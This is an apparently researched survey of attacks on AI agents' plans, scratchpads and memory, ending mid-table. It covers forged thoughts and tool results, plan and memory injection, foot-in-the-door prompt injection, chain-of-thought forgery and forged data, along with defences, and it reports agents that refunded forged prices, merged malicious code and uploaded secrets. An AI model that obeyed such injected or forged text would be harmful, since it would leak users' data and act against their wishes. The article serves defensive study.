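# Corrupting an AI agent's plan or scratchpad: attacks on intermediate reasoning state and defences against them

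## How an agent writes notes to itself and reads them back

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to act on files, websites or other systems. An ordinary program called the harness assembles the model's input, reads its output and runs the tools. The model's context is all the text it receives at one step, including instructions, tool results and its own earlier output. As it works, the agent also writes thoughts about what to do next, plans, notes, summaries and long-term records for its own later use. Together, these make up its intermediate state. The scratchpad is the part of the context or storage that holds its working thoughts.

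The agent reads this text back before it acts, so the text shapes what it does. An attacker who can change the intermediate state, or pass off outside text as part of it, can therefore steer the agent without altering the model or the user's request.

### One task, three calls to the model

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the design that most agents are based on. The model writes a thought and then an action. The harness carries out the action and returns the result of the tool call, known as an observation, and the cycle repeats.

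For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the minutes of a meeting and email the summary to a colleague called Dana. The agent has one tool for reading files and another for sending mail.

| Call | Context going in | Text the model writes | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, descriptions of the two tools, the user's request | A thought that it needs the text of the minutes first; an action that names the file tool and the file | Runs the file tool, then appends the thought, the action and the full text of the minutes |
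| 2 | Everything from call 1, plus the thought, the action and the minutes | A thought that condenses the minutes and notes that Dana should now get the result; an action that names the mail tool, Dana's address and the summary | Runs the mail tool, then appends the thought, the action and a delivery notice |
| 3 | Everything from call 2, plus the thought, the action and the notice | A thought that both parts of the task are complete; a closing message to the user | Finds no action, displays the message and stops |

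The harness sends the mail at action dispatch, when it turns the model's output into a real tool call. The model can only produce text in a format that the harness recognises. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the application is responsible for executing or refusing the requested call. The most basic design it describes adds the latest message to the history and makes whatever call the model requested, without comparing the call with the thought that came before or tracking that Dana's address came from the user while the body of the mail came from a file.

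In the notation of Yao and colleagues, an ordinary agent picks its actions from a set A, and ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from A can affect the outside world and returns an observation, while a thought from L does neither and is only added to the context. If c<sub>t</sub> is the context at step t, the next context is c<sub>t+1</sub> = (c<sub>t</sub>, thought). A thought can therefore influence what the agent does only because the model reads it later.

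Keeping an agent's thoughts in its context can improve its performance considerably. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best set of ReAct prompts solved 71% of 134 unseen games, against 45% for the best set with the thoughts removed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, the gain was small, from 25.7% to 27.4%. The model was PaLM-540B, which is now far out of date, but agents still keep their thoughts in the context.

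An appendix to the same paper shows a person changing an agent's behaviour by editing its thoughts. In one ALFWorld game, the agent failed because one of its thoughts contained a false statement. A person deleted that statement and added hints to a later thought, and the agent then changed course and finished the task on its own. Yao and colleagues presented this as an easy way for people to correct an agent, since it took two edited thoughts instead of dozens of typed actions. They gave only this one example and left systematic study for later. An attacker who could edit an agent's thoughts could use the same method to misdirect it.

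### What agents in 2026 do differently

In the original ReAct prompts, thoughts, actions and observations were all labelled plain text, and the model learned the format from a handful of human-written examples. Current agents keep the loop of thought, action and observation but separate the three more carefully. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, represents its history as a list of typed items. One type holds reasoning, as a short readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt. Another holds a tool call, with the tool's name and arguments in fixed fields, and a third holds the tool's output, with an identifier that links it to the call.

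Codex also gives the model a tool used only to update a task plan; some other agents write the plan to a file and reopen it as they work. When the conversation exceeds a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter substitute. In an early version, this was a summary written by the model, which became the input for everything that followed. Some agents also have memory that outlasts the conversation. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, separates the active context from stores that last for one session, stores that persist across sessions, and learned patterns of tool use. An agent with memory that persists across sessions may read back something it wrote weeks earlier in a conversation with somebody else.

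The model keeps no memory of its own between calls. Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, so until compaction each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The server can save time by reusing earlier computation where the text matches exactly, but this adds no information beyond the text itself. At its fortieth step, an agent therefore has no record of the thirty-ninth except the text in its input. If someone has altered that text, the model may detect that a passage reads oddly, but it has no original to compare it with.

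### Role tags and who outranks whom

The harness or the provider's server marks each part of the context with a role tag, which shows whether the text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. These tags are also text. According to Costa and colleagues, each pass through the loop turns the list of tagged messages into one string, which the model receives.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what each tag is supposed to convey. A user tag marks outside text that may be hostile and that the model should respond to. An assistant tag marks the model's own output, which it can trust and continue. A thinking tag marks the model's own reasoning, whose conclusions it should act on. A tool tag marks outside material that the model should use but never take instructions from.

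Prompt injection is hostile text that makes a model act against the wishes of its user or its operator, the business or developer that deploys it. Ye and colleagues describe it as low-privilege content usurping the authority of a more privileged role. The injection is direct when the attacker puts the text in the user's prompt, and indirect when the text arrives in something the agent reads. Costa and colleagues give an indirect example similar to the one above: a user asks for a summary of recent project emails to send to a manager, and one of those emails contains an order to forward private mail to a stranger.

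Developers have published rules for which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks its fixed "root" rules highest, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages, and guidelines that context alone can override. Assistant messages, tool messages, quoted text and other untrusted data have no authority. An instruction inside a tool result counts only if a higher level has delegated authority to it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) places trust in Anthropic, operators and users in roughly that order, though not as a strict hierarchy. Claude should treat instructions in tool results, documents and search results as information rather than commands. The same applies to reports from subagents, which are other copies of Claude to which it may assign parts of a task.

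The intended order of trust is fairly clear, but Chu argues that most agents in effect reverse it when they interact with the outside world, because they treat tool results as authoritative in planning even though those results come from the least trusted source. Chu calls this principal trust inversion.

The agent's own thoughts fit the scheme awkwardly. OpenAI's ranking gives assistant messages no authority, and the model should not let its own previous messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles. According to Ye and colleagues, text is marked as reasoning so that the model will trust it and act on it. Both positions can hold if the model can believe a thought without treating it as a source of permission. When the agent notes that Dana should now get the summary, it is only recording what follows from permission the user already gave. But the basic loop has no step that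 traces a thought back to the request that justified it, so on the next call, a thought that follows from nothing the user wanted looks much like one that does.

The assistant tag also does not prove that the model wrote the text. Under OpenAI's specification, the application sets the role of each message, and developers may submit "assistant" messages that the model never generated. This is convenient for developers, but it also lets anyone who can write to the stored history add text that is attributed to the model.

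### Four ways in

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, give a notation that helps to locate each attack. For an agent with a stored plan, and with their subscripts for sessions and steps left out, the context is

c = (p, d, k, h, P).

Here p is the user's prompt, d is outside data, k is fixed knowledge, including the system instructions, h is the history of the interaction, and P is the plan. In the example, p is the request about Dana, d is the text of the minutes, k includes the standing instructions and tool descriptions, and h accumulates the agent's past thoughts and actions. This task is small enough to need no stored plan, but a larger one might keep a numbered list of steps in P. The model uses c to choose an action, which then updates c. An attack adds a limited amount of text, δ, to one of the parts. Direct prompt injection changes p to p ⊕ δ,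 where ⊕ stands for insertion, and indirect prompt injection changes d to d ⊕ δ.

The letters mark where text came from, and the same content can move from one letter to another. The minutes enter as d, but by the third call the agent's own summary of them is part of h.

An attacker with access to d alone can plant a forged thought, which is outside text intended to pass for the agent's own reasoning. For example, the minutes might contain a paragraph in the style of the agent's deliberations, concluding that the summary must also go to an outside address. The attacker needs no access to the model, the harness or any storage. Ye and colleagues needed only a web page that they had asked an agent to summarise.

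The attacker can also get the model to write the corrupted thought itself. The minutes might state that company policy requires a copy of every summary to go to a certain records address. If the model accepts this, its own next thought will include the extra copy. The δ in d at one step then becomes part of h at the next, under a correct tag. This takes the same access as forging a thought. *Agent-Fence*, by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, tests a version of this called planning-layer manipulation, in which constraints that alter the plan arrive inside the evidence an agent gathers. The attacker can't reach the weights, the infrastructure or the private configuration, and works only through channels meant to take in outside information. Stopping two agents from writing to persistent memory reduced security failures from planning manipulation and from poisoned search material by up to 35%.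 The test was small and 35% is the upper figure, but the result suggests that part of the damage came from agents rereading their own contaminated notes.

Plan injection edits the stored plan directly, changing P to P ⊕ δ, so it requires write access to wherever the plan is stored. Patlan and colleagues note that stored context can be exposed on a user's device without proper encryption or access control, in a third-party cloud service, or through a compromised browser extension. They cite a publicly accessible database belonging to the AI company DeepSeek that exposed chat contexts and access tokens. This is good evidence that outsiders can reach stored context, though not that anyone has edited it. An attacker with write access does not need to alter the prompt, the web pages or the agent's code. In Patlan and colleagues' tests, plan injection still worked after added warnings and delimiters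 had blocked most attacks through web pages.

Memory injection plants false records in h. An attacker can do this directly, with the same write access that plan injection requires, or indirectly, by using an earlier prompt injection to make the agent save the false record itself. Members of the same team had already used the indirect method against ElizaOS, a platform for agents that handle cryptocurrency. Several users shared the poisoned history, and the agent retrieved it in later sessions with other people. Chu classifies attacks by whether they take effect in the same call as the planting, in the same session or in a later session. Attacks across sessions are hard to catch because the planting looks like a normal write to memory, the effect looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both.

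Whether an agent should trust a note that appears to be its own depends partly on whether the model wrote it. A harness that kept a reliable log of the model's output could in principle detect a forged thought, an edited plan step or an entry that someone slipped into a database. That log would not be enough to detect a thought whose goal came from a hostile document, or a memory that the agent saved after reading one, because the model did write those. To catch them, the harness would also need to track what the model had been reading at the time.

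## Steering a ReAct agent through its written thoughts

In November 2023 the security company WithSecure demonstrated two ways to steer an agent through its thoughts. An attacker can forge a thought together with the tool result that should follow it, or can lead the model to write a harmful thought itself. *Prompt injections could confuse AI-powered agents* (Pilkey, 2023) describes the work, which was led by the researcher Donato Capitella. He tested the attacks on an invented chatbot for an online bookshop, which ran on GPT-4 with LangChain, a widely used software library, as the harness.

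### The bookshop agent

The agent could list a customer's orders, look up the refund policy, check today's date and pay a refund. The policy allowed refunds only for unshipped orders placed more than two weeks earlier. Its standing instructions were to serve only the logged-in customer, get the date from its own tool and never from the customer, and check the order, policy and date before paying anything.

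In ordinary use, the agent followed the refund rules. A customer who had ordered *The Great Gatsby* on 27 September 2023 asked for a refund on 4 October. The agent fetched the orders, the policy and the date, and refused because only a week had passed. It also tended to refuse when a customer simply told it a different date.

The attack added text formatted like the agent's own record to the customer's request. The text contained a thought that called the date tool, then an observation that gave the date as 30 November, which would make the order eligible. The agent skipped its own date check because its context already seemed to contain one.

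A second forgery cost the shop more. The customer had paid $7.99 for *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which had already arrived, so no refund was due. This time the request included a forged call to the order tool and a forged order list, which showed the book as unshipped, ordered in August and priced at $7000.99. The agent never fetched the real list and refunded the forged price.

In both forgeries, the agent applied the refund policy to false facts without breaking any rule, so the attacker did not need a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to drop its restrictions. The harness looked for calls only in text that the model produced, so it never ran the forged calls, and the attack worked entirely through the false results.

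In WithSecure's other attack, the customer got the model to write the tool call itself, by asking it to repeat a passage that contained a call to the refund tool for $10,000.99. When the model copied the passage, the harness ran the call because the text was in the right format. This attack, though, fails if the model refuses to repeat the text. GPT-4 refused to repeat a call that would list another customer's orders, but complied when the passage labelled the customer number as an order number.

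These were single demonstrations, without success rates. The attacker was the customer typing into the chat. WithSecure pointed out that the same text could also reach the agent through a book review, but did not test this.

### Tools that check for themselves

WithSecure advised developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to build tools that limit the damage. The order tool should take the customer's number from the web session, or at least check the number the model supplies against it. The refund tool should look up the order, apply the policy and verify the amount before it pays. Every refund in the demonstration would then fail whatever the context contained, because the tool would rely on the shop's database instead of the order details supplied by the agent.

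This protection is much stronger than a warning in the prompt because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But the tool needs an independent record to check against. A refund tool can look up the price in a database. For the agent that emails a summary to Dana, the only record of who should receive it is the user's request, and checking that an address is valid doesn't show whether the user wanted the summary sent there.

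Harnesses have changed since 2023. Current agents usually run the ReAct loop through the model's tool-calling interface (Rashidi, 2026, *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*). The harness no longer searches prose for text that resembles a call, so a passage that the model merely repeats to the user should not be executed. This prevents the simplest version of the copied-refund attack, although an attacker may still persuade the model to issue a real call.

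Attackers can still forge an agent's history when it uses structured calls. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a modern version of the bookshop forgery against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A developer asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it is safe. Normally the agent reads the description of the change and then fetches the code. The attacker's description contains a fake call to fetch the code, followed by a fake result showing harmless code. All three agents treated the review as done and merged the real, malicious change.

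Each agent asked the user for approval before the merge, but the reasoning on the screen presented the merge as safe because it relied on the same false history. Typed fields keep the harness from confusing a description with a tool call, but the model still receives one string of text. WithSecure's remedy would also apply here. A merge tool could be built to run only if the harness's own log showed that the agent had fetched the code.

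### A harmless request before the harmful one

*Breaking ReAct Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2024) used InjecAgent, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, to measure how often text in a tool result can take over an agent's thoughts. The main tests covered 510 attacks that require a single harmful action, such as transferring money. Another 544 attacks were designed to steal data. GPT-4o-mini generated realistic tool results as the agents worked, so the tests involved no real systems. An attack succeeded if the agent called the attacker's chosen tool with the right parameters.

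Nakash and colleagues' own attack places a trivial request before the malicious one. In their example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug on a website. The agent reads a GitHub discussion of the bug, where the attacker has asked it first to add two and four and then to send the administrator's credentials to the attacker. The researchers call this a foot-in-the-door attack, after a 1966 psychology experiment in which people who had agreed to a small request became more likely to agree to a larger one.

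In some tests, the experimenters also wrote the agent's first thought after the tool result, which stated an intention either to carry out the attacker's requests or to do only the harmless sum. The success rates for the 510 direct attacks were as follows.

| Attack | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain injection | 30.3% | 70.5% | 57.5% | 9.3% | 41.9% |
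| Calculator request added | 71.8% | 96.0% | 93.9% | 65.5% | 81.8% |
| Plain injection, malicious thought inserted | 98.3% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 95.4% | 87.8% |
| Calculator request, harmless thought inserted | 96.4% | 96.5% | 95.9% | 83.3% | 93.0% |
| Calculator request, malicious thought inserted | 99.2% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 97.1% |

A request for simple arithmetic nearly doubled the mean success rate. GPT-4o-mini, which had resisted plain injection best, showed the largest increase. Other harmless requests, such as setting a timer or checking the weather, also worked. The mean success rate across eight tools for such requests was 76.4%.

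The evidence is weaker for requests that name a tool the agent doesn't have. Requests for a missing calculator still raised the mean success rate to 56.9%, but the mean across all eight missing tools was only 47.0%, and both Llama models fell slightly below their rates for plain injection. Success was also 13.1 percentage points higher when the harmless request came before the malicious one in the text, and 4.6 points higher when the agent was to carry out the harmless request first.

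These percentages leave out invalid outputs, such as calls to tools that do not exist. Nakash and colleagues describe the share of valid outputs as stable, but on Llama-3.1 it was 51.2% for plain injection and 88.8% with a harmless request. Multiplying these shares by the published success rates of 70.5% and 91.6% gives success in roughly 36% of all attempts for plain injection and roughly 81% for the foot-in-the-door attack (averaged over the eight tools). The published rates therefore understate the effect of the harmless request on Llama-3.1.

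### When the agent judges safety

Nakash and colleagues infer from the inserted thoughts that a ReAct agent judges safety mainly while it writes a thought and rarely reconsiders afterwards. Once the thought names an action, the agent nearly always takes it. The researchers suggest that training on examples in the ReAct format teaches models to follow each thought with the matching action, but they did not test this.

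In several successful attacks, the agent expressed doubt or even objected in its written thought, then did what the attacker wanted. These cases are consistent with the agent acting out of habit. They also show that an attacker does not always have to convince the model that an action is acceptable.

The paper's figures support a weaker claim than its text makes. The text reports compliance "above 83%" when a malicious thought follows plain injection, but the results table gives 77.6% for Llama-3.1 and 79.7% for Llama-3. On those two models, about a fifth of valid attempts failed even though the experimenters had already written the harmful intention into the agent's reasoning, so something after the thought must have stopped them.

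The Llama results are also hard to explain if the foot-in-the-door effect comes only from getting the malicious request into the agent's thought, because inserting a malicious thought directly should then work at least as well. On Llama-3.1, the inserted thought raised success from 70.5% to 77.6%, while the harmless calculator request raised it to 96.0%. Llama-3 shows the same pattern. Differences in the share of valid outputs may account for some of the gap, but the harmless request probably has an effect of its own, perhaps by setting a pattern of doing what the tool result asks.

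The experimenters could insert thoughts because they controlled the part of the context reserved for the agent's reasoning, which somebody who posts a comment on GitHub does not control. The 97.1% is an estimate of what happens once a harmful intention is in the thought, not of how often an outsider could put it there.

### Asking the agent to think again

If agents judge safety in the thought, a defence naturally belongs between the thought and the action. Nakash and colleagues tried three such defences and measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless thoughts that GPT-4o generated. Attack success rates here are averages over the four models.

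| Defence | How it works | Plain injection | With calculator request | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 41.9% | 81.8% | |
| Self-reflection | The prompt asks the agent to reconsider safety after each thought | 37.6% | 80.3% | 0% |
| Hesitation reflector | A separate model looks for doubt or reluctance in the thought | 34.3% | 69.8% | 0% |
| Safe reflector | A broader check asks whether it is safe and appropriate to proceed | 3.9% | 6.5% | 16% |

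Self-reflection helped very little. On GPT-4o-mini, plain injection succeeded slightly more often with it than without. The hesitation reflector can catch an attack only if the agent's thoughts already express doubt, so it misses harmful thoughts stated confidently.

The safe reflector stopped most attacks, but it had a false alarm rate of 16% per thought. If errors were independent, checking five thoughts per task would raise at least one false alarm in about 58% of harmless tasks. Nakash and colleagues warn that people who receive too many alerts stop reading them carefully. They also did not test an attacker who knew about the reflector and tailored the injection to it. Later checks compare the agent's behaviour with the user's request, which provides more information than whether a thought looks safe.

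### Where in the task the attack arrives

InjecAgent places the attack in the first tool result. In tests from May 2026, Rashidi varied the position from the first tool result to the fifth, using 20 scenarios that each called for three tools in sequence. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack succeeded in 60% of trials when the attacker's instruction appeared in the first result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third, and 0% in the fourth or fifth.

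Most of the decline has a mundane cause: the agent often finished the task before it called the tool that carried the injection. Rashidi separates this from resistance by writing the success rate at depth *d* as a product:

success(*d*) = P(agent reads the injection at *d*) × P(agent follows it, having read it)

For the first three positions this gives 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60, then 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20, then 0.35 × 0.29 = 0.10. The second factor also falls, from 0.67 to 0.29, and Rashidi suggests that harmless results from earlier steps establish a context that makes a strange instruction less influential. But the underlying counts (12 of 18, 4 of 7 and 2 of 7) are too small to establish a trend, and tasks that reach a third step may differ from those that don't. The zeros at the fourth and fifth positions are even less informative, because no scenario needed that many tools and the agent met an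 injection there in only five trials.

Claude Haiku 4.5 followed no injections at any position. In 9 of its 20 trials at the first position, it called no tools and so never saw the attack. These trials mainly show that an agent that avoids its tools is hard to attack through them, and is also less useful. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not act on the injected instruction, which is evidence of resistance.

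Changing the turn limit made little difference, because a successful attack often took only two steps, one to read the injection and one to obey it. At the first position, the attack succeeded 60% of the time with a limit of three turns, 60% with five and 65% with seven. A summary chart in the paper gives 10% for the three-turn limit, which contradicts the detailed results.

Rashidi proposes cleaning only the first tool result, which would have prevented 12 of the 18 successful attacks with little overhead. An attacker who knew about this policy could move the injection to the second result, where it succeeded in three of the four file-handling scenarios.

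### Constraints that outlast their source

An injection can also have delayed effects once the agent has written its contents into a thought. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, studied this with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Besides AgentDojo's standard injection, which imitates a message from the user, they used two that imitate obstacles, so that the attacker's goal looks like a step towards the user's. One is a notice that the data is only a preview and the agent must perform some action to load the rest. The other is a fake error message that recommends an action to clear the fault.

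Without defences, the standard message worked best on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 32.5% success against 12.0% for the fake notice and 7.1% for the fake error. On stronger models, the fake error worked better than the standard message, with 19.0% success against 2.3% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.9% against 5.1% on Gemini 3 Pro. Kim and colleagues suspect that the standard message appeared in the training data of recent models, which would explain why a new disguise worked better.

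One case shows how a false constraint persists. A user asks a banking agent to read a notice from the landlord and follow it. The real notice announces a rent increase of 100. The injected text adds that the file is in preview mode, and that the agent must first make a payment to an outside account and include a third person's bank details. The agent accepts this requirement in its next thought and searches the payment history for the details. The defence removes the injected text from the file, but the agent's thoughts about it remain in the context. The agent then sends the payment to unlock the file, even though the claim about preview mode is no longer in it.

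CausalArmor, the defence that Kim and colleagues propose, estimates whether a risky action depends more on the user's request or on a piece of outside content. If the outside content has more influence, the defence cleans it, replaces everything the agent wrote after it with a placeholder, and asks the agent to choose again. In the landlord case, the agent then returned to the rent task and looked for the scheduled payment it needed to change.

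Averaged over the models and attacks tested, attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time with the old reasoning masked and 1.75% with it left in place. The agents completed 75.1% of ordinary tasks with masking and 74.6% without it, so masking did no measurable harm. The difference in attack success is small because cleaning the source had already stopped most attacks, but about five in six of the attacks that still succeeded after cleaning depended on what the agent had already written. That fits Puppala and colleagues' finding that some of the damage comes from agents rereading their own contaminated notes.

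### Text optimised against the agent's reasoning

The attacks so far use text that a person could write by hand. *UDora* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2025) uses a program to search for the text instead. Earlier programs of this kind, such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), look for a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes a model begin its reply with a fixed phrase of agreement. A fixed opening suits agents poorly because they usually reason before they act, and each model reasons in its own style. UDora starts from the agent's own reasoning.

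The program first runs the agent with a trial string in the tool result, and records the agent's thought along with the probability of each token. It then looks for places in the thought where the name of the attacker's chosen tool would fit. The score for position *j* is

r<sub>j</sub> = (m + p) / (n + 1)

In this formula, n is the number of tokens in the tool's name, m is how many of its opening tokens the thought already contains at that position, and p is the average probability of those tokens and the next one. If the thought matches the first two tokens of a four-token name and p = 0.5, the score is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. The program writes the name into the highest-scoring positions and changes the string, token by token, to make the model more likely to produce the name there unaided. It then runs the agent again and repeats the process with the new thought until the agent calls the tool.

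The attacker edits the model's thoughts only during this search. In the finished attack, the model writes the thought itself in response to the attacker's string, so a log of the model's output would contain nothing forged.

Zhang and colleagues tested UDora on two open models of 8 billion parameters. They chose 100 InjecAgent cases in which an ordinary inserted instruction had failed to trigger the malicious action. They also used WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the attacker controls a product's title and wants the agent to pick that product despite its wrong brand, category or price.

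| Test and model | Plain injection | GCG | UDora, better search mode | UDora, any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 77% | 93% | 99% |
| InjecAgent, Ministral-8B | 2% | 50% | 72% | 97% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 15% | 56.75% | 61.75% |
| WebShop, Ministral-8B | 28.25% | 51.75% | 81.75% | 91.5% |

The last column counts a case as a success if any of several search settings worked, so it applies to an attacker who can try them all. The column before it is a fairer comparison with GCG, although it also uses the best number of insertion points. UDora still does much better than GCG there, which is good evidence that the agent's own phrasing is a useful target.

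The attack requires a great deal of access. The main experiments used the models' internal gradients, which only someone with a copy of the model can compute. Zhang and colleagues also attacked an email agent based on GPT-4o using only the token probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned, and the agent disclosed the contents of recent emails despite an instruction to keep them private. The researchers acknowledge that the method could fail against a service that returns only text. The attacker also needs to see the agent's thought to start the search, which isn't possible if the agent hides its reasoning, as Codex does by encrypting it. An attacker without this access could prepare a string on an open model and hope it works on the target. Zhang and colleagues report that strings from Llama-3.1 worked on Perplexity's search agent, but those strings accompanied harmful user requests rather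 than being hidden in a tool result.

### False data without a command

Developers have made considerable progress against injected instructions. In AgentDojo tests by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, followed such instructions in only 0.2% of 935 attacks with no added defence. But forged data misled the same agent in 49.1% of 108 attacks that contained no instruction to abandon the user's task.

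These attacks target the facts an agent relies on when it reasons, such as who sent an email or which button has which number. An attacker can write anything in the body of an email but cannot normally change the sender field. So the attacker includes text in the body that looks like the end of one email and the start of another, from a sender the user trusts. A conventional program still parses this as one email, but the model may read it as two.

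Choi and colleagues divide an agent's data into a trusted part D<sub>T</sub>, such as sender names and records of tool calls, and an untrusted part D<sub>U</sub>, such as message bodies. With I for the instructions, D<sub>A</sub> for the attacker's text and ‖ for insertion, a successful attack means that

LLM(I, (D<sub>T</sub>, D<sub>U</sub> ‖ D<sub>A</sub>)) ≈ LLM(I, (D<sub>T</sub> ‖ D<sub>A</sub>, D<sub>U</sub>)).

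The model gives nearly the same output as if the attacker had written in the trusted part. In an ordinary injection, the attacker's text would act as an addition to I.

Programmers have long protected databases from a similar problem by escaping untrusted text, which means marking its punctuation so that the database treats it as plain characters. This works because databases follow exact rules, but language models rely on resemblance and often treat escaped punctuation as if it were real. In tests on single questions about structured data, forged entries with escaped quotation marks misled six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 31% to 43% of cases. Forged entries with dollar signs in place of the quotation marks still misled GPT-5.2 in 38.8% of cases. A complete, well-formed fake entry worked much better than a few loose fields.

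The forged code review was one use of this technique. In another, a developer asked a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended. An attacker had posted a comment containing a fake second comment from the maintainer, with a command to run. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all ran the command. In a third, a fake "read more" button in a product review had the same identifying number as the real "buy now" button, and three browsing agents clicked it. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

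In all of these cases the agent is doing what the user asked, and its reasoning would be sound if the data were genuine. Checks that look for hostile instructions or for a departure from the user's goal therefore have little to detect. One detector of injected instructions flagged none of the 108 attacks. A checker that compares the agent's actions with the user's request flagged 14, and cited the forged data as the reason in only one of them.

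Random labels on the field names reduced the attacks' success rate from 49.1% to 28.7%. The attacks that still worked mostly added a false item to a list the agent was processing as a whole, such as transactions to total. Only strict tracking of where each piece of data came from stopped every attack, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

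## How models recognise their own reasoning, and how it is forged

Nakash and colleagues could insert thoughts directly into an agent's reasoning, which an outsider normally cannot do. Ye and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs that access. They wrote text in the style of a model's reasoning and put it in a user's message or on a web page. The role tag correctly marked the text as coming from outside the model, but many models acted on it as if it were a conclusion they had already reached.

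Ye and colleagues call the attack chain-of-thought forgery. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer or action. They attribute the attack's success to role confusion, in which a model infers who wrote a passage from cues that an attacker can imitate, mainly its style, even when the tag indicates a different writer. If they are right, removing fake tags from web pages does little to help, and training a model to recognise known attacks doesn't fix the main weakness.

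### The attack

The attacker starts with a request, Q, that the model would refuse. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives Q with samples of the target's reasoning and writes a passage, C, that imitates their style and concludes that an invented policy allows the request. The attacker sends Q ⊕ C as a single message, without refining it. Some models hide their reasoning, so Ye and colleagues used prompts that made it appear in the visible answer and took their samples from there.

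They tested this on six OpenAI models with StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The models complied with 0% to 4% of plain requests and standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, o4-mini and the two open gpt-oss models complied more than 80% of the time, and the three GPT-5 models between 17% and 52%, for an average of about 60% across all six. The attack also worked on three models from other developers: GLM-4.6 (92%), Kimi-K2-Instruct (84%) and MiniMax-M2 (74%).

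In the agent test, Ye and colleagues asked an agent with a command line and a file of secrets to summarise a Wikipedia page. They hid a command in the page's code, where a human visitor would not see it, telling the agent to upload the secrets to an outside server. With the command alone, agents attempted the upload in 0% to 2% of trials, except for gpt-oss-20b, which did so in 26%. A second version of each page added one paragraph of forged reasoning, which concluded that the rules permit such uploads. The rate of attempts rose to between 56% and 70% on every model. These figures count all attempts, whether or not the file arrived.

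In one published transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious code in the page. The agent first noted that it was not allowed to upload secrets, then uploaded them anyway.

All of these models date from 2025. In June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models now mostly resist the attack.

### Bad arguments in the right style

Forged reasoning adds both an argument and a style, and the agent test could not separate their effects. Ye and colleagues separated them in chat by replacing the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as that the user has a lucky coin or is wearing a green shirt. The attack succeeded 60% of the time with absurd justifications and 63% with plausible ones, so the quality of the argument made almost no difference.

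They then had Gemini rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose while keeping its argument, and average success fell from 61% to 10%. They also asked Gemini for less repetition, so the plain versions may have included fewer claims of permission. That probably doesn't explain a drop of 51 percentage points, but style was not quite the only thing that changed.

Together, the two results are hard to explain if the model treats the forged passage as it would a stranger's claim. In that case, a bad argument should persuade it less than a good one, and putting the same argument in plainer words should make little difference.

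### Measuring which role the model perceives

Ye and colleagues used probes to study the models' hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a model uses to represent a token, and a probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers to find out what information they contain.

A probe of this kind trained on ordinary conversations could learn the style of reasoning and ignore the tag, because text under a reasoning tag nearly always sounds like reasoning. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of web and other general text for each model and made five copies of each passage, tagged as system, user, chain of thought, assistant or tool text. Because the copies had identical wording, the probe could distinguish them only by the tag's effect. They also added filler text to keep the probe from using a token's position as a clue, and left the tags' own tokens out of the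 training data.

The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. For a token t with hidden state h<sub>t</sub>, it gives each role r the probability

P(r | h<sub>t</sub>) = exp(w<sub>r</sub> · h<sub>t</sub> + b<sub>r</sub>) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(w<sub>s</sub> · h<sub>t</sub> + b<sub>s</sub>),

where training sets the weights w and b, and the sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues define

CoTness(t) = P(CoT | h<sub>t</sub>),

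which is the probability the probe assigns to the token being the model's own reasoning. Userness and Toolness are the matching scores for the user and tool roles.

Ye and colleagues applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b had reasoned before each answer. The reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with the correct tags and 83% with every tag removed. When they wrapped the whole conversation in a user tag, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. The probe was trained only to detect the effect of tags on the hidden state, yet it responded to the style of the text when no reasoning tag was present. They conclude that the model represents text tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning in much the same way, and that style has the stronger effect.

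A similar test on four open models put real users' messages under a tool tag. The messages should have lost their Userness, but they kept between 76% and 88%, and their Toolness never exceeded 20%.

### Confusion and attack success

In the StrongREJECT attacks on gpt-oss-20b, the forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, higher than the 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Ye and colleagues suggest that the forgery has a higher density of the typical markers than real reasoning does. They also removed features of the style one at a time.

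| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness | Attack success |
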